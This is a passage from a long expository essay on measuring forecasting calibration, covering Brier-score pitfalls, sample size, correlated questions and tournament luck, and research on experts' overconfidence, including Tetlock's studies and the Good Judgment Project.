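That is a worst case, and he would normally do better. But if the events were independent, and her 90% events really had a 70% chance and her 30% events a 30% chance, his expected score over the first hundred forecasts would be about 0.229, compared with 0.230 for hers. His early corrections are too erratic to help much. For example, if her first 90% forecast comes true, he gives her second 90% event a 100% chance. A more cautious outsider would start from her stated figure and move away from it only as the evidence accumulated.

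A forecaster who calibeats another under the Brier score may not do so under a different proper scoring rule. Foster and Hart construct an example in *Proper Calibeating*.

### How many forecasts it takes

If the forecaster had made only ten 90% forecasts and seven had come true, her success rate would still have been 70%, but she would have had much less reason to adjust her forecasts. The table gives the chance of a success rate of 70% or lower if the events are independent and each has a 90% chance of happening.

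| Forecasts at 90% | Number that came true | Chance of so few successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7% |
| 20 | 14 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 21 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 35 | 0.007% |

If a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each and only seven happen, the result is unremarkable, because about 7 in 100 perfectly calibrated forecasters would do that badly or worse. If only 35 of 50 such events happen, the figure falls to about one in 13,500.

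Her overconfidence is also unusually large. A smaller error, such as 90% forecasts that come true 85% of the time, is still worth knowing about but much harder to detect. Halving the error roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed. For a test with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated forecaster and an 80% chance of detecting a real error, that means roughly 20 forecasts at 90% if the true rate is 70%, about 70 if it is 80%, and about 250 if it is 85%.

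Those forecasts are all at a single probability, so a person who uses the whole scale may need several hundred in total before any one group is large enough. Comparing the actual score with the self-expected score makes better use of a small record because it pools all the groups, but errors can then cancel out, as described above.

Very confident forecasts need even more data to check. A forecaster whose 99% forecasts come true only 94% of the time would still get fifty out of fifty right about one time in twenty.

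An examiner who checks many groups of forecasts for miscalibration will find some that look miscalibrated by chance. If ten independent groups each have a 7% chance of looking as bad as seven in ten, the chance that at least one will is about even. A bad result is stronger evidence of miscalibration if the examiner picked out that group before looking at the results.

### The effect of grouping

Forecasters don't always use round numbers, so an analyst usually has to group nearby probabilities before calculating the parts of the score. The choice of groups can make forecasts look miscalibrated when they aren't, or hide real miscalibration.

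When each group contains few forecasts, luck can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes a hundred forecasts, ten at each of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, her measured calibration error will average about 0.017 through luck alone. That is almost as large as the overconfident forecaster's 0.02. If she instead made fifty forecasts at 90% and fifty at 30%, luck would produce an average error of about 0.003, so an error of 0.02 would be much stronger evidence of miscalibration.

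If the same forecaster gave a hundred different probabilities and the analyst put each in its own group, every group would contain one event, which either happened or didn't. Correcting each forecast to match its group would turn it into 0 or 100%, so her calibration error would equal her entire Brier score and her discrimination would look perfect. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* identifies a milder form of this problem in any finite record. The split overstates how good a forecaster's score could be after correction, because the correction is fitted partly to luck.

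Wide groups, by contrast, can hide miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster says 80% twenty times and 19 of the events happen, and says 100% twenty times and 17 happen. If the analyst puts all forty forecasts into one group, the average forecast is 90%, and 90% of the events (36 of 40) happened. The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, although her 80% forecasts were too low, her 100% forecasts were too high, and the events she was surer of happened less often.

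The parts no longer add up to the right total either. If the analyst replaces every forecast with the group's average of 90%, the parts add up to 0.09, but the forecaster's actual Brier score is 0.11. Siegert avoids this by calculating the parts as differences between scores, using her original forecasts. He also mentions methods that fit a smooth curve to the results instead of sorting them into groups. These make better use of sparse data, but the analyst has to choose the curve's shape or smoothness.

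### Related questions count for less

The arithmetic so far assumes that the events are independent. Suppose instead that the fifty 90% forecasts came in ten sets of five, with each set depending on a different election. One surprising result could make five forecasts fail together, so the record would contain much less evidence about the forecaster's calibration than fifty independent forecasts would.

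Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. If n forecasts fall into clusters of m questions, and the outcomes within a cluster have correlation r, then

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

The correlation r is 0 if the outcomes in a cluster are unrelated and 1 if they always stand or fall together. The bottom of the fraction is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of an average. For the fifty forecasts in clusters of five:

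| Correlation within a cluster | Effective number of forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 17 |
| 1 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.5, thirty-five successes in fifty provide about as much evidence as twelve in seventeen. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 2% of the time, which is still suspicious but much more likely than one in 13,500. Asking more questions about the same ten elections doesn't help much, because at this correlation the effective number of questions can never exceed 20, even with a thousand about each election. Ten more questions, one about each of ten further elections, would add more.

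The formula requires an estimate of r, and a record with few clusters gives only a rough one. The formula also assumes that clusters are equal in size and independent of each other. Even so, a guess of 0.2 or 0.5 is usually more realistic than the zero that people assume when they simply count forecasts. Any positive correlation among the 64 questions about AI would mean that luck could move scores over a wider range than Metaculus's simulation showed. The pool's score would then be even weaker evidence of miscalibration, and weaker evidence of skill too.

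Repeated forecasts on one question share a single outcome, so counting them as separate tests of calibration would greatly overstate the evidence. In the geopolitical contest that Merkle and Hartman analysed, competitors submitted a forecast every day until the question closed, so a question open for three months could produce ninety forecasts from each competitor. The organisers averaged each question's daily scores and then averaged across questions, which kept long questions from dominating the overall score.

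### Winning a contest

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes the effect of difficulty, but not the effect of luck. If a forecaster is always ten percentage points away from a true chance of 50%, her errors worsen her score by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves her score on each question by about 0.1 in either direction. Over a hundred questions, the effect of luck on her average shrinks to 0.01, the same size as the effect of her errors. MacKay calculates that she has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true chances exactly. Over four hundred questions, that chance falls to about 2%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a Metaculus simulation in which a noisy forecaster beat a perfect one 24% of the time over fifty questions.

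Although these odds favour the better forecaster, the winner of a large contest may not be one of the best. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated contests with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true chances ran from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to thirty percentage points, and each error was equally likely to be up or down. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant with a typical error of ten points beat one with an error of fifteen points 78% of the time. But the overall winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate of the 300, and the most accurate contestants never won.

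This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, which are close to the truth. Their scores are therefore similar, and as a group they are hardly more likely to win than one of them would be alone. Contestants who are ten points off disagree with each other. Most of them score worse than the best forecasters, but there are many of them, and a few will by chance have erred toward what happened on most questions.

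Aldous illustrates this with a hundred questions that all have a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always gets an average score of 0.25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26 and about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. One who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected score of 0.29, but with more variation. Aldous estimates that the winning score in a field of 300 would be around 0.23, which is better than the perfect forecaster can get.

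The result depends on how accurate the contestants are. When Aldous gave even the best contestants typical errors of fifteen points, the more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, though less reliably than most people would guess. His model also assumes that contestants err independently. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts won't spread as evenly around the truth as the simulated ones. Aldous considers this the more serious limitation, and it means the simulations can't show how often real winners are merely lucky. They do show that finishing first in a contest of a hundred questions is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, and that finishing fortieth is weak evidence against it.

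A prize for first place makes things worse because it can tempt a leader to turn cautious, as MacKay did, and those behind to exaggerate. Near the end of a contest, someone in third place who believes an event is 55% likely may have a better chance of winning if she reports 100%, since an honest forecast would probably leave her in third.

To judge one forecaster, the size of the margin is more informative than the rank. MacKay's rule of thumb is that if two people's probabilities typically differ by about ten points, a difference of more than 0.02 in their average scores over a hundred questions is unlikely to be luck. He applied this rule to the 2010 York football contest, which he had won by 0.002, and concluded that he had probably been lucky. The rule works for two people chosen in advance, but it is less safe for someone picked because she won, since the lucky winner in Aldous's example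 beats the perfect forecaster by about 0.02. A second contest with new questions would be a better test, because luck in the first contest has no effect on it.

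## What people know about their own accuracy

In most fields it takes years to build a record of several hundred settled forecasts. It is much quicker to ask a forecaster or her colleagues how accurate she is, and if their answers were reliable, most people wouldn't need the record.

### Ratings by colleagues

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, and ecology. They met in groups of 13 to 25 at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After the experts had briefly described their training and experience to one another, each privately rated everyone in the group, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer test questions about the subject of the meeting. The researchers measured a person's status by the average rating from the others in the group. Each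 group then answered five to ten factual questions, whose correct answers came from sources such as unpublished experimental results and regulatory databases.

The experts largely agreed about who would do well. Across all the workshops, people's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them. The agreement was strong even in groups of near-strangers, who had only a one-minute introduction to go on. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues rated them. In every workshop, colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience.

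But these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Colleagues' ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop, either for people's first answers or for the answers they gave after seeing the group's estimates and, in most cases, discussing them.

But the groups were small. With twenty people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant by the usual standard. In nine of the twelve correlations, higher-rated people tended to be more accurate. The average across the six workshops, giving larger groups more weight, was about 0.19 in each round, which could still be luck. Each person's accuracy was also measured only roughly, from a handful of questions, and this would hide part of any real relationship. Status may therefore be a weak guide to accuracy, but a correlation of 0.19 would account for less than 4% of the variation.

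Burgman and colleagues compared people's accuracy only with their peers' ratings of them, not with their ratings of themselves. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, so the self-ratings were probably poor guides too, but two measures with a correlation of 0.85 can still differ in how well they predict a third. The researchers also measured accuracy as the distance between a person's best guess and the truth. That doesn't measure calibration, which depends on whether people knew how uncertain their guesses were.

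Every group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but status didn't predict who. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find such people is to test them.

### Experts' ranges

Researchers can test whether experts know how uncertain they are by asking for ranges instead of best guesses. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) gave forty questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each person was an expert on one topic and a novice on the other. For each question, people gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. The researchers told them to expect about four misses in forty, but they missed about 24 on average.

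In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues showed 136 other students the questions that asked for a percentage and asked them to guess how often each group's ranges had contained the correct answer.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the truth, percentage questions | 44% | 41% |
| Ranges that contained the truth, quantity questions | 43% | 36% |
| What the students expected, percentage questions | 75% | 48% |

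On the percentage questions, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth than the students', which should have raised their success rate. But they were also narrower, which lowered it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the quantity questions, the experts' ranges were no narrower, and the experts did modestly better. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because students had trouble making their ranges wide enough for the IT quantities, which averaged over 27 billion. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

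The experts knew more about the subject but were hardly better at judging how far to trust their knowledge. An expert's range can still be more useful than a novice's. If a house sells for $500,000, an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 helps a buyer more than one of $200,000 to $800,000. Narrower and better-centred ranges also tend to get better interval scores.

The students who guessed at these results correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges centred closer to the truth, and they were roughly right about novices. But they overestimated how often experts' ranges would contain the truth, both for professionals and for their fellow students. This suggests that people expect too much of themselves on subjects they know.

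People have some idea that their ranges are too narrow. When researchers ask them afterwards what share of their 90% ranges contained the truth, they typically give a figure below 90% but above the real one. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Önkal and others that found this among experts and novices forecasting exchange rates. A forecaster who thinks about her answers as a set may notice some of her overconfidence, but she will still underestimate it.

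### Remembering old forecasts

A forecaster without a written record might try to check her accuracy from memory. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) describes a 1972 test of how well that works, using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the visit, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall each probability or, if they couldn't, to put down what they would have said at the time. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

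For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. This hindsight bias appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though chance could just about explain the difference. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened, where only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not clearly different from half.

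Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers. According to that line, someone who gave an event a 20% chance and later believed it had happened would remember giving it about 61%. Her real Brier score for that forecast would be 0.64, but she would calculate 0.15 from memory. Errors of this size could lead her to sincerely think a poor record was a good one.

Trying to ignore a known outcome doesn't remove its influence on people's answers. In another experiment that Fischhoff and Beyth describe, people learned how various events had turned out and then had to answer as if they didn't know. Their answers were closer to those of other people who knew the outcomes than to those of people who didn't.

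### More information, more confidence

Confidence can also rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes one of the earliest and best-known experiments on this, which Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. Eight clinical psychologists, eighteen graduate students and six undergraduates read a case study in four parts about "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran.

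In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists and students read a case history of a patient called Joseph Kidd in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about Kidd and stated how confident they were. Their average confidence rose from about 33% after the first part to 53% after the last, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have produced 20%. Oskamp used only one patient, and a few misleading questions could account for the low scores, but they would not explain why confidence grew so much while accuracy barely changed.

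A likely reason is that extra details made the story more coherent without making it more informative. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, note that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can leave a person very sure. Kahneman experienced this in the Israeli army, where he interviewed and tested candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each candidate and could tell how well that person would do. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

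His experience also shows a limit of feedback. He knew from the statistics that his assessments were poor overall, but each one still felt right when he made it. To benefit from such statistics, a person has to apply them even to judgements that feel like exceptions.

### Seeing bias in others

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people rated themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average person. They called this the bias blind spot. Some people really are less biased than average, so the ratings alone can't show that any particular person is wrong. But most people can't be much less biased than their peers.

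In anchoring experiments, a number that people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it, yet they are usually confident in those estimates and deny that the number had any effect. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Based on earlier research, the first group's estimates should be about $35,000 higher, because the high number makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, while the low one makes them think of Volkswagens.

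Their denial is understandable, because they can observe that certain cars came to mind but not which cars would have come to mind after a different question. Kahneman and Klein point out more generally that a correct intuition feels no different from a mistaken one. An experimenter can detect the bias by comparing two groups, but a person reviewing her own estimate has nothing to compare it with.

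### Do the least skilled know the least about themselves?

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students in the bottom quarter on tests of grammar, logic and humour typically thought they had done better than about 60% of their peers. Students in the top quarter underrated themselves, guessing that they had done better than 70% to 75% of their peers when they had done better than about 87%.

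Kruger and Dunning argued that the lack of skill that causes people's mistakes also keeps them from recognising those mistakes. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, will break them without realising it. The two researchers thought the best students had a different problem. These students found the test easy and assumed everyone else did too.

Krueger and Mueller objected in 2002 that statistical effects could produce much of this pattern even if poor performers had no special lack of insight. Suppose that nobody in a class has any idea how she did, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile because people tend to think they are somewhat above average. The bottom quarter, whose real average is about the 12th percentile, would overrate themselves by about 53 points. The top quarter, at about the 88th, would underrate themselves by about 23. The worst students would look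 much less self-aware than the best, even though all of them knew equally little about how they did.

Real guesses are somewhat related to performance, but where the relationship is weak, a milder version of the same pattern appears. The relationship is weak partly because the test measures performance imperfectly. Some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck on the day, and a more reliable test would have placed them closer to their own guesses, an effect known as regression to the mean.

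Burson, Larrick and Klayman added another objection in 2006. They found that people at all skill levels tend to rank themselves high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, the tendency that Moore and Healy describe. Poor performers therefore ranked themselves far too high on easy tasks but looked accurate on hard ones, where the best performers ranked themselves far too low.

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) replied with five new studies and a reanalysis of earlier data in *Why the unskilled are unaware*. The team included Kruger and Dunning, who were defending their own theory. In one study, 124 psychology students estimated their results right after a difficult exam. The bottom quarter put themselves at the 61st percentile when they were at the 15th. They also thought they had scored 30.4 points out of 40, but they averaged 22.2. Misjudging their classmates can't explain this second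 error, because estimating one's own points doesn't require a comparison with anyone.

To correct for regression to the mean, the researchers used a second exam to measure how consistent the students' scores were, then recalculated the results as if the first exam had been perfectly reliable. The bottom quarter of students still overestimated their percentile by about 44 points, down from 49, and their score by 7.2 points, down from 8.4.

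Ehrlinger and colleagues also tested whether poor performers privately knew better but wouldn't admit it. They offered some students $100 for saying exactly how many of twenty logic questions they had answered correctly, and showed them the cash to prove that the offer was real. Nobody won the $100, and the offer made the estimates no more accurate. At a shooting competition, they tested gun owners, who averaged 34 years' experience, on firearms and safety. The lowest scorers again greatly overrated themselves, and the chance to double a $5 payment didn't make their estimates more accurate.

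The reply makes it unlikely that poor performers are only pretending, and shows that an unreliable exam accounts for little of their error. It is less convincing against the rest of Krueger and Mueller's objection. The top quarter of the exam class guessed 32.9 points and the bottom quarter guessed 30.4, although their real scores were more than twelve points apart. If every student had guessed 32, the average guess, the bottom quarter would have been about ten points too high and the top quarter about three too low. The real errors were about eight and two. Students with equally little insight and equal optimism would therefore have produced nearly the same result.

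Earlier studies cited by Ehrlinger and colleagues support Kruger and Dunning more directly: poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But someone who wants to use a self-assessment doesn't need to settle the dispute, because on either account a student who guesses 31 out of 40 could easily be near the top of the class or failing.

Another explanation is that people know how good they are but expect to do better next time. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, had members of a local bridge club predict their results before each session for two months. They knew how skilled they were compared with the other players, remembered their past results without bias, and learned after every session how accurate their predictions had been. They were still overconfident, especially the weaker players. They could have made better predictions by using their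 past results as forecasts.

### Where people do know

Some of the strongest evidence that experts can judge their own uncertainty comes from bridge. Each hand begins with an auction that sets the contract, the number of tricks one side commits to winning. In a 1987 study by Gideon Keren, players gave the probability that each contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

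Keren's experts and Simons's club players were different people answering different questions, so the two results don't conflict. Keren asked about a single hand, a question that serious players face many times in an evening and see answered within minutes. Simons asked people how well they would do over a whole session, where it is easier to be too optimistic.

A second challenge to the evidence for overconfidence came from Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin, who argued separately in the 1990s that much of the apparent overconfidence in general-knowledge tests came from researchers' choice of hard or misleading questions. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, and relies on the rule that the one with a top football team usually is. If the rule works for 80% of city pairs, she is right to be 80% confident, and she will get about eighty right in a random sample of a hundred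 pairs.

An examiner looking for interesting questions among those hundred pairs might keep all twenty exceptions and thirty ordinary pairs. The person answering would still be 80% confident, but would get only thirty of the fifty right, or 60%. She would look overconfident, even though her confidence matched how often the rule works where she learned it. When Gigerenzer's group drew pairs of German cities at random, average confidence closely matched the share of correct answers. Juslin likewise found overconfidence on questions people had picked out as good test items, but little on questions drawn at random.

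This argument makes many older findings about general knowledge hard to interpret, but it is weaker against the studies of ranges. McKenzie and colleagues list one of Juslin's own studies, from 1999, among those in which ranges of this kind usually contained the truth only 30% to 60% of the time. The argument also doesn't explain Oskamp's result, because the questions stayed the same while confidence rose. And it gives forecasters little reason to trust their confidence, since people tend to ask for forecasts when the usual rules look doubtful. A forecaster who keeps the confidence she learned on ordinary cases will make forecasts that are too extreme on those questions.

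Other researchers have argued that random variation alone can make people look overconfident. If a forecaster's stated probabilities vary randomly above and below what her knowledge supports, her highest ones will include many that are too high by chance, so those events will happen less often than she said. In his review of the field, *Confidence in judgment*, Harvey (1997) objects that these researchers seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists set out to explain. He concludes that no single theory accounts for all the influences on confidence. A listener should still discount the forecaster's highest probabilities, whether the cause is random variation or a steady bias.

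### Learning from feedback

The bridge experts' success and the clinicians' failure raise the question of when experience teaches people how far to trust their own judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had spent much of his studying the successes of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but largely agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain regular signs of what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

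Klein's side of the argument had strong examples. Experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies and had found out soon afterwards which ones were infected. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice, but a share's price already reflects most of what anyone could use to predict it, so the trader has little to learn.

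The signs don't have to guarantee an outcome. Poker meets both conditions because a good player learns to recognise favourable bets, even though she loses many of them. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found expertise among astronomers, livestock judges and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

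Feedback can also mislead people about their own accuracy. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so a scored record would have made him look like an excellent forecaster.

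The two conditions concern whether someone's intuitions are accurate, but calibration requires more. A nurse may learn which babies are ill without learning how often she is right when she feels 90% sure. To learn that, she would need a record of her own probabilities and the outcomes. Weather forecasters build such a record as part of their job, and Burgman and colleagues point out that each forecast has the forecaster's name on it.

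Training may also help. In a 1982 study that McKenzie and colleagues discuss, auditors gave ranges for the account balances in financial statements, and their 98% ranges contained the true balance 93% of the time. The students and IT professionals did far worse. But the researchers had first trained the auditors in detail to express uncertainty as probabilities, and also let them revise their answers, so auditing experience may not have been the cause.

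Someone who has learned to judge her own accuracy on one kind of question may not be able to judge it on another. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than they predict hail. They advise judging an intuition by how regular the situation is and how much practice the person has had in it, and giving little weight to how confident she feels. By that test, a forecaster whose questions take five years to settle has little basis for knowing her own accuracy, because even a long career would give her few chances to learn from the results.

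## What scored records have shown about experts

Experts on politics seldom get the quick, clear results that bridge players and neonatal nurses learn from. A forecast about whether a government will survive may take years to settle, and by then few people remember exactly what the expert said. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years recording such forecasts and their outcomes, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

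### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people from fields such as political science, economics and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the study, each question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. A question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock and colleagues put the total at about 29,000 predictions. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, gives 82,361, probably because that figure counts the three probabilities for each question separately.

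The experts were overconfident. The same review reports that about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was over 20 points when they made long-term forecasts in their own fields.

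Tetlock also found that the experts barely beat a rule that gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. They did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but even the best experts fell far behind the better statistical models, as Mandel and Barnes (2014) note in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field made an expert more accurate.

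The economist Bryan Caplan thought it was unfair to compare experts with a method that gives every outcome an equal chance, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so a random guess could never be that an economy would grow by a million per cent. Experts would have looked better if some questions had been easy. This is a good reason not to repeat the popular claim that the experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But Collins points out that the experts also did poorly against simple extrapolation, and Caplan's objection doesn't excuse that result, because extrapolation was tested on the same questions.

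Some experts forecast better than others, depending on how they thought. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. The foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. They also learned more from unexpected results. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have changed their mind after such a result, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%.

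A listener who judges experts by their prominence may therefore choose badly. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of the book, Tetlock says that commentators with the qualities the media prize tended to have poor judgement. Television producers want people who defend a position tenaciously, which hedgehogs do well.

### How the experts explained their misses

Experts whose forecasts failed said that the event had almost happened or would still happen. They also blamed bad luck, according to CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that summarised the book. Many showed hindsight bias when they recalled their forecasts.

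Tetlock saw similar defences in the argument over Iraq while he was finishing the book in 2004. Supporters of the invasion had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction and meet little resistance. When both predictions failed, some said the weapons would still turn up, or that Saddam Hussein's party had moved them to Syria. Others admitted the error but said it had been prudent to overestimate him. Others said removing him would eventually bring large benefits.

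Some of these may be good arguments about whether to invade, but they don't change the forecast's score. Bad luck is a fair excuse for some failures, but it would take a lot of bad luck for a forecaster to be wrong on 27% of the predictions she was sure of.

The experts as a group have a stronger defence. Moore and colleagues, who include Tetlock, point out that the experts had no training in using probabilities, no practice, no reward for accuracy and, perhaps most importantly, no prompt and clear feedback. Tetlock had also promised them anonymity, because wary professionals would not otherwise take part, so nobody's reputation depended on the results. His study shows how experts forecast when little depends on it, and they may be able to forecast better.

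This can't be the whole explanation. Tetlock found that experts were much more overconfident about the distant future of their own fields than about short-term questions outside them, where their overconfidence was only about 3 points. Yet they had no more training, feedback or reward for those short-term questions.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament that gave forecasters much of what Tetlock's experts had lacked. Five research groups competed, and Tetlock helped to lead the winner, the Good Judgment Project. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of the project, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions.

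The forecasters were volunteers from professional societies, universities and science blogs. About a quarter had a PhD, but the project didn't choose them for their knowledge of the topics. IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. It avoided events it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Most questions settled within a year, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question settled. They received regular Brier scores, saw their names on a leaderboard and earned $150 to $250 a year if they stayed to the end.

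Moore and colleagues measured a forecaster's confidence in each forecast as the probability she gave to the outcome she thought most likely. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance therefore counted as 70% sure that it wouldn't happen. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

Even that small gap may be partly due to chance. The half a million forecasts were scored against only 344 outcomes, so chance would typically move the accuracy figure by two or three points. On a new set of questions, the forecasters might therefore show no overconfidence, or twice as much.

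Moore and colleagues found that forecasters did worst when they were most confident. Forecasters claimed to be certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those were right. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true more often, 90% of the time. The most confident forecasts were especially unreliable soon after a question opened.

As a question's closing date approached, forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Among Oskamp's clinicians, only confidence rose noticeably. New information about an election or a ceasefire is often more useful than another chapter of a patient's life story, and sometimes it nearly settles the question.

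### Training, teamwork and experience

The project assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, with or without an hour of training. The training taught them to consider how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could. It also included a warning about overconfidence and a short test with feedback on their calibration.

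| Condition | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people who worked alone, training cut overconfidence by more than half, mainly by making them less sure, and the effect lasted all year. Luck in the outcomes is less of a worry here than with the overall gap, because people in all four conditions drew on the same set of questions. But Moore and colleagues can't say which part of the training worked. They also suspect teams helped because the members were strangers whose only shared task was to be accurate. Colleagues who have to get along may be less willing to contradict one another.

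Calibration did not improve with further years of experience. People were well calibrated in their first year and about equally well calibrated in their third, despite all the scores they had seen by then. If practice and scores were the main reason for the good results, newcomers should have been worse. However, everyone received feedback, so the data can't show how people would have done without it.

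The forecasters also rated their own expertise on each question, but these ratings were not strongly related to calibration, accuracy or Brier score. In the second year, they compared their expertise with that of others answering the same question by placing themselves in one of five equal groups, from 1 (least expert) to 5 (most expert). Accurate ratings would have averaged 3, but the average was 2.44. The forecasters were slightly too sure of their forecasts, yet they tended to underrate their expertise relative to others. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people can be too sure of their judgments without overrating themselves against others.

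### Superforecasters

Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called "superforecasters", in elite teams. Moore and colleagues left superforecasters out of their calibration figures. Some of the experts the project consulted expected the plan to fail, because people with lucky scores one year should fall back towards the average the next. This worry was reasonable, since the most accurate contestants never won in Aldous's simulations.

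Tetlock and colleagues report that the superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back in the second year, when the averaged forecasts of five twelve-person teams beat the accuracy target IARPA had set for the fourth year. Luck could not have carried over to new questions, so much of their success must have had another cause.

That cause may not have been talent alone. The superforecasters now worked with other excellent forecasters and had a flattering title to live up to, and both may have improved their scores. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this, and they planned experiments to test how ordinary forecasters would do if labelled "late bloomers" and how superforecasters would do without their title.

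### Weather forecasters and economists

Moore and colleagues say their volunteers' calibration was similar to that of the weather forecasters Murphy and Winkler studied in 1977. The meteorologists' next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. The volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week of each question and 0.10 on its last day.

The similarity is less exact than these numbers suggest, because the questions may not have been equally hard. A question about a treaty, for example, may be easy on its last day because newspapers have already reported the answer. Moore and colleagues also don't say whether both sets of scores use the same scale. Their calibration curve, which runs close to the diagonal, is better evidence that the forecasters were well calibrated.

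Professional economists forecast quantities rather than yes/no events. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs, they divide 100% among ranges for a figure such as next year's inflation (below 0%, 0 to 1%, 1 to 2% and so on). A 2024 study of these answers by Campbell and Moore found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). Their main problem was being too sure of their figures, and they showed little sign of optimism.

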